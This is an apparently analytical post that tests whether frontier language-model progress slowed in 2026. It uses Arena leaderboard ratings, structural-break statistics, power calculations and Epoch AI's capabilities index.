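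The March 2025 copy of the leaderboard allows a small test. If models scatter around a trend line, a long wait should follow a large jump, because later models need time to reach the high score. If the jumps are random, their size should be unrelated to the wait that follows. OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o made the two largest jumps, 47 and 29 points, and the two longest waits followed them, 96 and 92 days. Across the seven records from April 2024 to January 2025, the correlation between a jump and the wait after it is 0.84. But the copy is missing two leaders, the August 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini-Exp-1114. Adding them at their published scores lowers the correlation to about 0.6, which could easily be chance with eight pairs.

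### GPT-4's year at the top

The best-known flat stretch began when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. On Arena, versions of GPT-4 held first place from about 10 May 2023 until March 2024, according to a news report reproduced by HITB. When Claude 3 Opus took over, Willison (2024) wrote in *The king is dead* of GPT-4's year that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up".

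The flat stretch ended after Claude 3 Opus, which scored less than one ECI point above GPT-4. The frontier then gained almost 16 more points in less than ten months, by 17 December 2024. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, 17 models led the index, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

Arena had a shorter pause of the same kind. In the March 2025 copy, the frontier gained only 6 points from 6 November 2023 to 12 May 2024, or about 3 a quarter. GPT-4o came out the next day, and by late February 2025 the frontier had gained another 148 points, or 47 a quarter. The choice of dates exaggerates the contrast, but a forecast extrapolated from the slow rate in May 2024 would have been far too low.

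GPT-4's jump in score and the pause that followed fit a straight line plus noise fairly well. GPT-4 scored about 7 ECI points above GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of March 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier was rising by about 8 points a year at the time, so the jump equaled roughly ten months of progress, and the pause lasted almost twelve months. Both numbers are rough because GPT-4's score has an uncertainty interval of 18 points.

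Random jumps at a constant rate fit the period as a whole less well. After GPT-4, the sixteen completed leads up to April 2026 averaged 49 days. If leads ended at random with that average, any one lead would have less than a one in a thousand chance of lasting 352 days. The later leads are also more regular than chance would usually make them. The longest of sixteen random waits should be around 166 days, but the longest was 98. Companies plan their releases, and more of them now compete for first place than in 2023. (Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, however small, and some of these leads would be longer if only statistically significant increases counted.)

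One flat year ended in rapid gains, so nearly a year without progress at the top is compatible with a rising long-run trend. The flat stretch of 2026 may still end differently.

### Testing for a break at a known date

Segmented regression fits the broken line directly:

frontier = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − τ) + error

The last slope term is zero before τ and grows afterwards, so the two segments meet at the break. If τ is known, we can test whether d differs from zero with an ordinary t-test.

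The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, also allows a sudden change of level at the break. It compares one line through all n observations with two separate lines, one before the date and one after it. If S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, then

F = ((S − S₁ − S₂) / 2) / ((S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4))

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With eight quarters before the date and three after it, F must exceed 4.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

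This threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the series, for example because a company had announced a change in its release policy. It is not valid for testing whether progress on Arena slowed in early 2026, because that date was chosen by looking at where the chart goes flat.

### Searching for the date

An analyst who tries many dates and reports the best one will find a "significant" break too often. Ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so testing fifty candidate dates raises the false alarm rate much less than fifty independent tests would, but the rate is still well above 5%.

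The sup-F test corrects for the search for a break date. It calculates F at every candidate date, takes the largest value and compares it with a higher threshold, which Donald Andrews worked out in 1993. For a change in one coefficient in a long series, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. The usual version doesn't test dates in the first or last 15% of the series, because one of the segments would be too short. Arena's history covers about fourteen quarters, so the test can't find a break in the last two.

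Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method extends the search to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error, then tests whether adding one more break improves the fit by more than picking the best-fitting date would by chance. The analyst must also set a minimum length for each segment, and in a series with few records, that choice can determine whether a recent slowdown counts as a break.

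An information criterion compares the descriptions without a significance test. The two most common ones, for a model with k parameters, are

AIC = n × ln(S/n) + 2k and BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

A lower value is better. An extra parameter lowers the value only if the improvement in fit outweighs the parameter's penalty, which for BIC grows with the number of observations.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this approach to the ECI. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted a broken line to those records, trying 5,000 dates for the break. The date with the smallest squared error was 8 April 2024, when the slope nearly doubled.

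| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Single line, 2 parameters | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Broken line, 4 parameters | 43.6 | 47.0 |

AIC and BIC both favour a break, but not by much. The AIC values imply an F statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. That is well above 4.6, the threshold for a break date chosen in advance, but only slightly above 8.7, the threshold for a date found by searching a long series. The second threshold is only a rough guide for 17 points around a rising line. Both criteria also count the break date as one parameter, even though Epoch AI tried thousands of dates. If the date counted as three parameters, BIC would favour the single line (50.4 against 52.7 for the break), while AIC would still favour the break.

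Epoch AI also bootstrapped the 17 records, drawing 2,000 new samples. The broken line had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%, so the result doesn't depend on one or two records. These percentages don't give a false alarm rate, however, because the samples repeat any chance pattern in the original 17 records. Measuring false alarms requires simulating records whose underlying trend is a single straight line and counting how often the same procedure finds a break.

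The date of the change is much less certain than the change itself. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the whole interval falls before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. That was the first of the reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) that Epoch AI connects with the acceleration. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes the same timing problem in data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The fitted break in that series also comes before o1-preview, in February or March 2024, and several models on the faster trend aren't reasoning models.

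The fitted break may come too early because the line's two segments have to meet, so the line can't jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden rise in level as well as a steeper slope, the best-fitting line would start its steeper climb before the jump in order to reach the new level. A fitted break date is therefore weak evidence about what caused a change.

### Comparing forecasts

Analysts can also judge a description by how well it predicts data they haven't used. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares eight kinds of curve this way, including a straight line, a broken line and an exponential. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. Unnecessary breaks usually make such forecasts worse, so this method penalises them without a separate penalty formula.

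On three of the exercise's four measures of capability, the best forecasts came from separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with both a jump and a change of slope between them. That agrees with the explanation for the early break date. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data were not enough to determine the shape of the acceleration.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single line fit best. But that series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break. A test can find no break because the trend was steady or because the series was too short.

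Epoch AI repeated the analysis with different versions of the frontier series. One version draws a sloping line from each record to the next instead of holding the level flat between records, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. Anyone could run the same comparison on Arena's full published leaderboard history.

### Why records break the usual assumptions

Standard tests assume independent errors, but a lucky model pushes up every later record until the trend catches up.

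Sampling the frontier's level every day makes the problem worse. A year with eight records becomes 365 observations, and a test that treats them as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty. In the extreme case, if one model stays in first place with 1,500 points for three quarters, a regression on the three quarterly levels gives a slope of exactly zero with a standard error of zero, which looks like proof that progress had stopped.

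Records can also cluster without any change in the underlying process. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011) gives the example of a symmetric random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step up or down. The chance of a record at step N is about 1/√(πN), or 6% at the hundredth step, but it rises to one half if the previous step set a record. If companies build each model on the last one, success may persist in a similar way, and a cluster of records followed by a pause can look like a break in the trend.

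The best remedy is to simulate the whole procedure. The analyst generates releases from a straight line plus noise, takes the running maximum, searches for a break and records the largest F statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the right threshold is the value that only 5% of the simulated statistics exceed. A second set of simulations, with random jumps instead of a steady trend, gives the threshold for testing that alternative. Including major releases that didn't take first place also helps, because their scores provide more evidence about the trend.

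### What three quarters can reveal

Even with the right threshold, a short series can detect only large changes. Suppose the frontier's level at the end of each quarter scatters around a line with independent errors of 10 points. The standard error of a slope is the error divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances from the middle date. For n equally spaced quarters that sum is (n³ − n)/12, so

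standard error of the slope = 10 × √(12 / (n³ − n))

| Quarters of data | Standard error, in points a quarter |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.8 |

The slope estimate quickly becomes more precise as quarters are added, because each one adds an observation and lengthens the period the line covers. To detect a slowdown, the analyst compares an old slope with a new one. With eight quarters before the break and three after it, the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 7.1²), or about 7.2 points a quarter, and nearly all of it comes from the three recent quarters.

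This table gives the chance of detecting a slowdown at the 5% level, with eight quarters before a known break date.

| Fall in the quarterly gain | 3 quarters after | 4 quarters | 6 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11% | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| 10 points | 28% | 56% | 94% | over 99% |
| 15 points | 54% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 points | 79% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
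| 31 points | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With three quarters of data, an analyst would therefore usually detect a fall from 40 points a quarter to 20, and almost always one from 40 to 9. The analyst would miss a fall from 40 to 30 about seven times in ten, and would miss a fall from 20 to 10 just as often, even though the rate of progress had halved. If the analyst had to search for the date of the slowdown, the fall would have to be about 27 points a quarter for an 80% chance of detection.

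The figure of 10 points for the noise is optimistic. In the March 2025 copy, the frontier's level at five successive quarter-ends scatters around its trend line by about 21 points if the last quarter ends in late February 2025, and by 9 points if every date is a month later. The chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 9 is 99% with 10 points of noise, but 57% with 20.

The noise estimate must also come from earlier data. Fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom, so an analyst who estimated the noise from those points alone would have to multiply the standard error by 12.7 to get a 95% margin. With a standard error of 7.1, that margin would be ±90 points a quarter.

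If the frontier moves by random jumps, a few slow quarters are even weaker evidence of a slowdown. Each jump permanently changes the level, so uncertainty accumulates, whereas noise around a straight line has no lasting effect. The eight jumps between November 2023 and February 2025 imply a standard deviation of about 29 points for the gain in one quarter. Comparing eight earlier quarters with three recent ones then gives a standard error of about 20 points, and a true fall from 40 to 9 points per quarter would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. The strength of the evidence from three slow quarters therefore depends heavily on whether progress is a steady trend or a series of jumps, and eight jumps are too few to determine which.

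### A detection test on synthetic data

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, tested how soon its method would detect an acceleration. The test used artificial data with an acceleration at a known date, because nobody knows the true date of a change in real data.

In the main example, models appear at random dates over ten years, and their capability rises at a steady rate that doubles at the start of 2027. The simulation adds random noise to each model's capability, generates 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty and gives each model scores on a random quarter of them. From these scores alone, the method has to estimate the models' capabilities, pick out the frontier, fit a line with one change in slope and search for the date of that change. It raises an alarm if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set factor.

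With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

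The method detects accelerations quickly, but it also raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, it raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an acceleration is under way. Even if the method never misses one, an alarm should raise that to only about 40%, since 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.40. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further study, not as proof.

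On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep, just short of the preset twofold threshold. The tests covered only sudden changes. Epoch AI's post on the same work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, notes that real accelerations might be more continuous and that detecting them would require other methods.

The finding that an acceleration can be detected in two to three months doesn't apply to a slowdown on Arena. An acceleration produces record scores more often, so evidence of it builds up quickly. Records become rarer during a slowdown, which leaves an analyst with less new evidence for detecting it.

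## The leaderboard's record from 2023 to 2026

On the recent version of Arena's rating scale, gains fell from about 22 points a quarter in 2024 to about 11 in 2026. People who argue for a slowdown usually cite a larger drop, from about 40 points a quarter to 8 or 9, but those two figures come from different versions of the scale. The smaller drop is harder to distinguish from chance.

### The frontier series on one scale

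Arena's list of 22 November 2026 gives ratings for the leading models but only a rank for most older ones. The missing ratings come from two earlier lists: a copy of Arena's full table of 5 December 2025, and the top thirty models of March 2026 in *AI Text Arena*, from the benchmark-tracking site CodeSOTA.

The lists can be joined only if the rating scale stayed the same between them. Eleven of the leading models appear in both the December and March lists, and their ratings changed by between −9 and +8 points, with an average change of +1. Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking), the version of Anthropic's February 2026 model that reasons before it answers, was rated 1,502 in March and 1,503 in November. The scale therefore seems to have been stable since late 2025, at least near the top.

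| Record-setter | Date | Rating | 95% margin | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,286 | ±5 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 1,313 | ±4 | 27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 1,322 | ±3 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | 9 April 2024 | 1,324 | ±4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 1,345 | ±3 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 1,387 | ±5 | 42 |
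| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 1,401 | ±4 | 14 |
| Grok 3 preview | 24 February 2025 | 1,410 | ±4 | 9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 1,443 | ±6 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, final version | June 2025 | 1,448 | ±3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 5 August 2025 | 1,449 | ±3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 1,453 | ±3 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 (thinking) | 17 November 2025 | 1,472 | ±4 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 1,486 | ±4 | 14 |
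| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 February 2026 | 1,496 | ±6 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 9 February 2026 | 1,503 | ±6 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 June 2026 | 1,504 | ±4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 September 2026 | 1,507 | ±7 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 1,520 | ±7 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | by 28 October 2026 | 1,527 | ±9 | 7 |

Ratings up to GPT-4.5 come from the December 2025 list, those from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro from the March 2026 list, and the last six from the November 2026 list. For the 2026 models, the dates are when they joined the text leaderboard, mostly taken from LMArena's changelog. Their margins come from the March and October lists, so later votes will have narrowed them. Models were matched to rows in the December copy by developer, vote count and rank order. Models close in rank could have been confused, but that would change a rating by only a point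 or two.

As of November 2026, recent votes have not changed the ranking order of the older record-setters. Given their ratings, Carbon should win 80% of battles against the original GPT-4.

The list of record-setters differs from the one in the March 2025 copy. Claude 3 Opus was 3 points below GPT-4 Turbo in that copy but is 9 points above it here, and DeepSeek-R1 no longer holds a record. Both lists omit several leaders that companies later withdrew, such as Gemini-Exp-1114. Their omission affects the figures for single quarters but not the total.

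Reading off the frontier at the end of each quarter gives these gains:

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Average of full quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 0 | 0 | 27 | 9 |
| 2024 | 9 | 23 | 42 | 14 | 22 |
| 2025 | 42 | 5 | 5 | 33 | 21 |
| 2026 | 17 | 1 | 16 | 7 by 22 November | 11 |

The frontier rose at almost the same rate in 2024 and 2025, and about half as fast in 2026. It rose even more slowly in 2023, which included most of GPT-4's long lead, so the first two years of the record look more like an acceleration than the start of a decline.

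Most of the gain in 2026 also came in two short bursts. The frontier rose by 17 points between 6 and 9 February, as the two versions of Opus 4.6 joined, and by 23 points between 25 September and 28 October. It rose by one point in the seven and a half months between them. Argon joined the leaderboard on the last day of the third quarter. If it had joined a day later, the frontier would have gained 3 points in the third quarter and 20 in the fourth.

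### Scores published at the time

The top scores that readers saw at the time tell a different story, especially in 2025.

| List | Leader | Published score | Rating in the series above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 1,253 | 1,322 |
| March 2025 | Grok 3 preview | 1,404 | 1,410 |
| 25 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,477 | 1,448 |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,451 | 1,448 |
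| 5 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1,491 | 1,486 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1,502 | 1,503 |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,528 | 1,527 |

The published scores and the series agree closely from October 2025 on. Before that, they differ by up to 69 points, and not always in the same direction.

The June 2025 score is from Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of Arena's data made for users of a chat application. It lists a Google model, almost certainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, in first place with 1,477. In October, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* still listed the same model first, but with 1,451. The top published score had fallen by 26 points in a little over three months, although the leader had not changed. The June copy gives rank under style control in a separate column, which suggests that the score beside it was calculated without style control.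 Making style control the default could therefore account for much of the drop. The new weighting of battles in July may also have contributed, as may the new interface, which had lowered the Gemini models' ratings.

The gap for Claude 3 Opus matters more, because the estimate of 40 points a quarter comes from that period. These are the changes between the March 2025 copy, which has no style control, and the list of December 2025:

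| Model | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,247 | 1,322 | +75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 1,250 | 1,313 | +63 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1,285 | 1,345 | +60 |
| o1-preview | 1,335 | 1,387 | +52 |
| o1 | 1,351 | 1,401 | +50 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1,404 | 1,410 | +6 |

Mixtral 8x7B, the anchor in LMArena's earlier charts, rose from 1,114 in the data that *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* collected in early 2025 to 1,198 in the December list. Newer models rose less than older ones, so the scale was compressed as well as shifted. For example, Grok 3's lead over the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 154 points to 97.

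Style control is probably the main cause. Claude models rose relative to small models from other companies, as they did in the first results Li and colleagues reported. Between the early 2025 data and the December list, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 88 points, GPT-4o mini gained 42 and o1-mini gained 29. The weighting, filters and prompts also changed in those months, so comparing these two lists cannot isolate the effect of style control.

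Gemini 3 Pro is an example of a smaller kind of error. On 5 December 2025, seventeen days after it joined the leaderboard, it had 1,491 points from 13,801 votes. By March 2026 it had 1,486 points from 42,000 votes. In November 2026 it was in 24th place. The models around that place had between 1,482 and 1,487 points in Arena's data for late October, so its rating had hardly changed since March. Grok 4.1 (thinking), which had led for one day before Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 1,481 to 1,472, while the two versions of Claude Opus 4.5, which never led, rose by 3 and 7 points. Selection bias would make new leaders lose a few points while other models gain, but each of these changes is about as large as the margins of error.

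The correction slightly weakens the case for a slowdown. The frontier gained 36 points by November 2026 if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's 5 December score, but 41 if measured from the model's later, better-supported rating.

### The argument for a slowdown, premise by premise

The argument can be set out in five claims:

- In a single snapshot, that of 22 November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,503 points and Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527.
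- Opus 4.6 became the best model in February and Carbon in late October, so the frontier rose by 8 or 9 points a quarter.
- In 2024 the frontier rose by about 40 points a quarter.
- Both rates are on the same scale.
- The difference between them is too large to come from sampling error or from the timing of releases.

If all five hold, ratings at the top have slowed by more than three quarters.

The two November ratings are secure. Carbon's is less certain because it had only 4,403 votes on 28 October, with an interval from 1,518 to 1,537. Even with that early margin of error, the 24-point gap is unlikely to be smaller than 14 points or larger than 34, a rate of 5 to 12 points a quarter. If Carbon's rating falls further as votes come in, the rate will be lower. Argon's rating, by contrast, rose from 1,517 on 22 October to 1,520 a month later.

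The figure of 8 or 9 points a quarter is arithmetically correct, since 24 points in 261 days is 8.4 a quarter. However, the choice of starting date lowers the rate. The period begins on the day Opus 4.6 set a record, so it leaves out the 17 points by which that model beat Gemini 3 Pro but includes all of the long wait that followed.

The frontier also gained about 40 points a quarter in 2024, but only on the early-2025 scale without style control. The fourth claim is therefore false. On Arena's current scale, the frontier rose from 1,313 at the end of 2023 to 1,401 at the end of 2024, or 22 points a quarter. For the year to 24 February 2025, the current scale gives 24 points a quarter, compared with 38 from the one-snapshot method.

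Style-controlled and uncontrolled ratings both have known biases, so neither gives a definitive rate for 2024. A comparison with 2026 is valid as long as it uses the same version in both years. In style-controlled ratings, the rate fell from 22 points a quarter to around 10. Arena's public dataset also contains uncontrolled ratings for the 2026 leaders, which would allow the same comparison without style control. The 2026 rate could also be higher on that scale, as the 2024 rate was.

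The frontier gained 99 points in the year to 22 November 2025 and 41 in the following year. Sampling error cannot explain this 58-point drop, which has a margin of error of about ±13 points if the errors in the three ratings are independent.

The timing of releases is a better explanation. Gains averaged 21.6 points over the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025, with a standard deviation of 15.7, and 11.3 points over the three full quarters of 2026. If quarterly gains are independent draws, the standard error of the difference is 10.6 points, about as large as the difference, so three quarters like these would not be unusual even if the underlying rate had stayed the same. By the earlier power calculation, three quarterly gains are almost always enough to detect a fall from 40 points a quarter to 9, but usually not enough to detect one from 20 to 10. Correcting the scale therefore reduces both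 the size of the slowdown and the strength of the evidence for it.

### Other start and end dates

A choice of dates can favour either side, so the fairest test applies the same window to each year. Gains are in points a quarter:

| Window | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year (2026 to 22 November) | 22 | 21 | 11 |
| Twelve months to 22 November | 19 | 25 | 10 |
| 9 February to 22 November | 24 | 27 | 8 |
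| 9 February to 24 September | 30 | 19 | 0.4 |

The rate in 2026 is the lowest in every row, so the slowdown appears whichever of these dates are used, but its size depends on them. In late September 2026, an analyst could have reported that progress on Arena had practically stopped. Five weeks later, the same calculation gave 8 points a quarter. Moving its start date four days earlier, before Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard, would have given about 14.

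The twelve-month windows are the most reliable, because each includes several records and covers every season. The leader in November 2025 should win 64% of its battles against the leader from a year earlier. The leader in November 2026 should win 56% of its battles against the November 2025 leader.

The frontier rose more slowly in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025, but it also rose slowly in 2023. From April to December 2023 it gained 27 points, or 9 a quarter, all from one release. The record can therefore be read as a slowdown in 2026 or as two fast years between two slow ones. The 2023 ratings are the least certain in the series, though, because they rest largely on old votes from a smaller group of users.

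### The average of the top ten

The average of the top ten slowed too, but a few months later than the leader.

| List | Top score | Average of the top ten | Tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | 1,491 | 1,462 | 1,445 |
| March 2026 | 1,502 | 1,487 | 1,474 |
| 22 November 2026 | 1,527 | 1,509 | 1,501 |

Between December and March the average rose by 25 points, or about 22 a quarter. From March to November it rose by 22 points, or 8 a quarter. The best ten models on the December 2025 list that had come out by December 2024 averaged 1,347, so the average had risen by about 115 points in the year to December 2025, or 29 a quarter. That last rate is somewhat too high because some of the best models of late 2024 have left the list, but their absence is unlikely to explain a drop from 29 to 8 points a quarter.

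Six of the top ten models in November 2026 are from Anthropic, with ratings between 1,501 and 1,507. The top-ten average therefore depends heavily on one company's models. Including only one model from each company gives a different result.

### Each company's own series

The table shows each company's best listed model on the same scale. The November list includes scores for only the top fifteen models. None of these are from OpenAI or xAI, so those companies' best models can have at most 1,493 points, the score of the fifteenth-place model.

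| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | November 2026 | Gain in 2025 | Gain in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,351 | 1,491 | 1,527 | 140 | 36 |
| Meta | 1,335 | 1,335 | 1,512 | 0 | 177 |
| Anthropic | 1,372 | 1,471 | 1,507 | 99 | 36 |
| OpenAI | 1,387 | 1,457 | at most 1,493 | 70 | at most 36 |
| xAI | 1,334 | 1,481 | at most 1,493 | 147 | at most 12 |
| **Average of the five** | 1,356 | 1,447 | at most 1,506 | 91 | at most 59 |

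Four of the five companies gained much less in 2026 than in 2025, so the slowdown isn't limited to the leader. Google's 2025 gain is overstated because the experimental models that led the leaderboard in late 2024 are missing from the data, but this doesn't affect the slowdown at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Meta is the exception. Llama 4 Maverick, its main release of 2025, has a lower rating than its best model of 2024. The Muse models then took the company from far behind to fourth place. Without Meta, the average gain falls from 114 points in 2025 to at most 30 in 2026.

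Anthropic's models show the clearest plateau. Opus 4.6 reached its present level in February. In October, two of its successors, Opus 4.8 (1,482) and Opus 5 (1,491), were rated lower than Opus 4.6. In November, Opus 5.5 was only 4 points above Opus 4.6. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, joined the text leaderboard on 11 September and is not in the top fifteen.

Companies lower on the leaderboard kept gaining faster. Between December 2025 and late October 2026, the score of the best model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, rose from 1,428 to 1,487, Z.ai's from 1,426 to 1,481, and Alibaba's from 1,433 to 1,483. These gains of 14 to 17 points a quarter are larger than those of Google or Anthropic over nearly the same period.

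Companies with ratings near 1,490 or 1,500 slowed, while those that started lower kept rising. Either a compressed upper range or ordinary catching up would produce this pattern, so it doesn't settle whether the scale or progress itself has changed. Models from both Google and Meta have passed 1,510, which rules out a hard ceiling near 1,500.

### A forecast from early 2025

A forecast made before the slow period is a useful check because the forecasters could not have chosen a baseline to suit the result. The best-known one is in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which was written mainly to predict how well AI agents would do at programming and cybersecurity tasks. The paper fits a line to ratings against release dates, using only models that no earlier model had beaten.

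The line usually quoted from this work rises by about 159 points a year. Its predictions for two versions of GPT-5 were 24 to 36 points too low. It predicts a score of 1,601 for the best model of late October 2026, but Carbon scored 1,527, which is 74 points lower. Progress appears to have gone from ahead of the line's predictions to far behind them in little more than a year.

That reading is wrong, because the quoted line almost certainly describes the best open-weight models, which were catching up with proprietary ones at the time. This also explains why Claude 3 Opus and Grok 3 both lay about 70 points above it. The paper tested its methods on 38 models with downloadable weights, nine of which set a record when they came out, from Vicuna-7B in 2023 to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024. A new least-squares fit through those nine rises by 160 points a year and passes within about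 6 points of the quoted line in early 2024.

The change of scale adds to the error. The same nine models have higher ratings in the December 2025 list than in the paper, but the oldest gained 110 points and the newest only 43. A line fitted to these newer ratings rises by 126 points a year instead of 160. It predicts 1,420 for GPT-5, whose best version had 1,437 in that list. It predicts 1,573 for late October 2026, which reduces Carbon's shortfall from 74 points to 46. The change of scale therefore accounts for more than a third of the 74-point shortfall, and style control is probably the largest part of that change.

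The open-weight models are still the wrong comparison for the frontier, and other lines give quite different forecasts:

| Models behind the line | Slope, points a year | Forecast for late October 2026 | Carbon's distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models, ratings of early 2025 | 159 | 1,601 | −74 |
| The same nine, ratings of December 2025 | 126 | 1,573 | −46 |
| Proprietary record-setters in the paper's agent data, ratings of December 2025 | 59 | 1,496 | +31 |
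| Frontier at quarter-ends, December 2023 to December 2025 | 90 | 1,564 | −37 |
| Frontier at quarter-ends, March 2023 to December 2025 | 81 | 1,549 | −22 |

The line through the proprietary models is too flat because the paper gives some OpenAI models the release date of the first version in their family but the rating of a later one. This makes the early frontier look better than it was. GPT-3.5, for example, is dated March 2022 but has the rating of its January 2024 version.

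The two lines fitted to the frontier series are the best guides. Carbon is 37 points below the line that starts in December 2023, just inside its 95% prediction range of about ±39 points. It is 22 points below the line that starts in March 2023, well inside that line's range of ±42. Both ranges are too narrow because they treat the errors at successive quarter-ends as independent. The frontier of late 2026 is lower than any reasonable extrapolation of the previous two or three years, but the shortfall could still be ordinary scatter around a straight line.

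The paper's back-tests could not have revealed an error this large. Using dates to predict ratings, and ratings to predict benchmark scores, was the second most accurate of its six methods, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for frontier models. But some of the test periods were only two months long, while a forecast for October 2026 is for twenty months ahead. According to the paper, ratings also have meaning only within the pool of models that produced them, so a forecast rating is best read as a future model's strength relative to the models of early 2025, not as the number a later leaderboard would show.

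## Progress on measures other than preference votes

The yearly gain in Arena's top rating fell from 99 points in the twelve months ending in November 2025 to 41 in the following twelve. Over the same period, the yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from benchmark results instead of votes, rose from 16 points to 21. The scales have different units, so only the directions of these changes can be compared.

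### How Epoch AI builds the index

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly full marks and the test no longer separates them. The ECI joins many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them in a June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

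expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the second model. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The fit estimates all three quantities at once, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the easy benchmark, an old model scores 50% and a newer model scores 82%, which puts the newer model 15 points ahead on the fitted scale. On the hard benchmark, the newer model scores 38% and the latest model scores 62%, which puts the latest model another 10 points ahead. The latest model is then 25 points above the old one.

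Arena needs only one anchor because the 400 in its formula sets the size of a point. The ECI needs two, since each benchmark has its own slope. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the distance between the best model of June 2024 and the best of August 2025. The fit uses no release dates or training costs, and nothing in it forces the scores to rise at a steady rate. (Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues that introduced the method, and some of its staff worked on it, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.)

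### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI rose 8.3 points a year before the trend break of April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it, which it reports as an acceleration of about 90%. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one. The later rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, so it is much more certain that the rise sped up than by how much.

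Epoch AI did a newer analysis with data from 1 September 2026, splitting the models by type instead of by date. It found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning.

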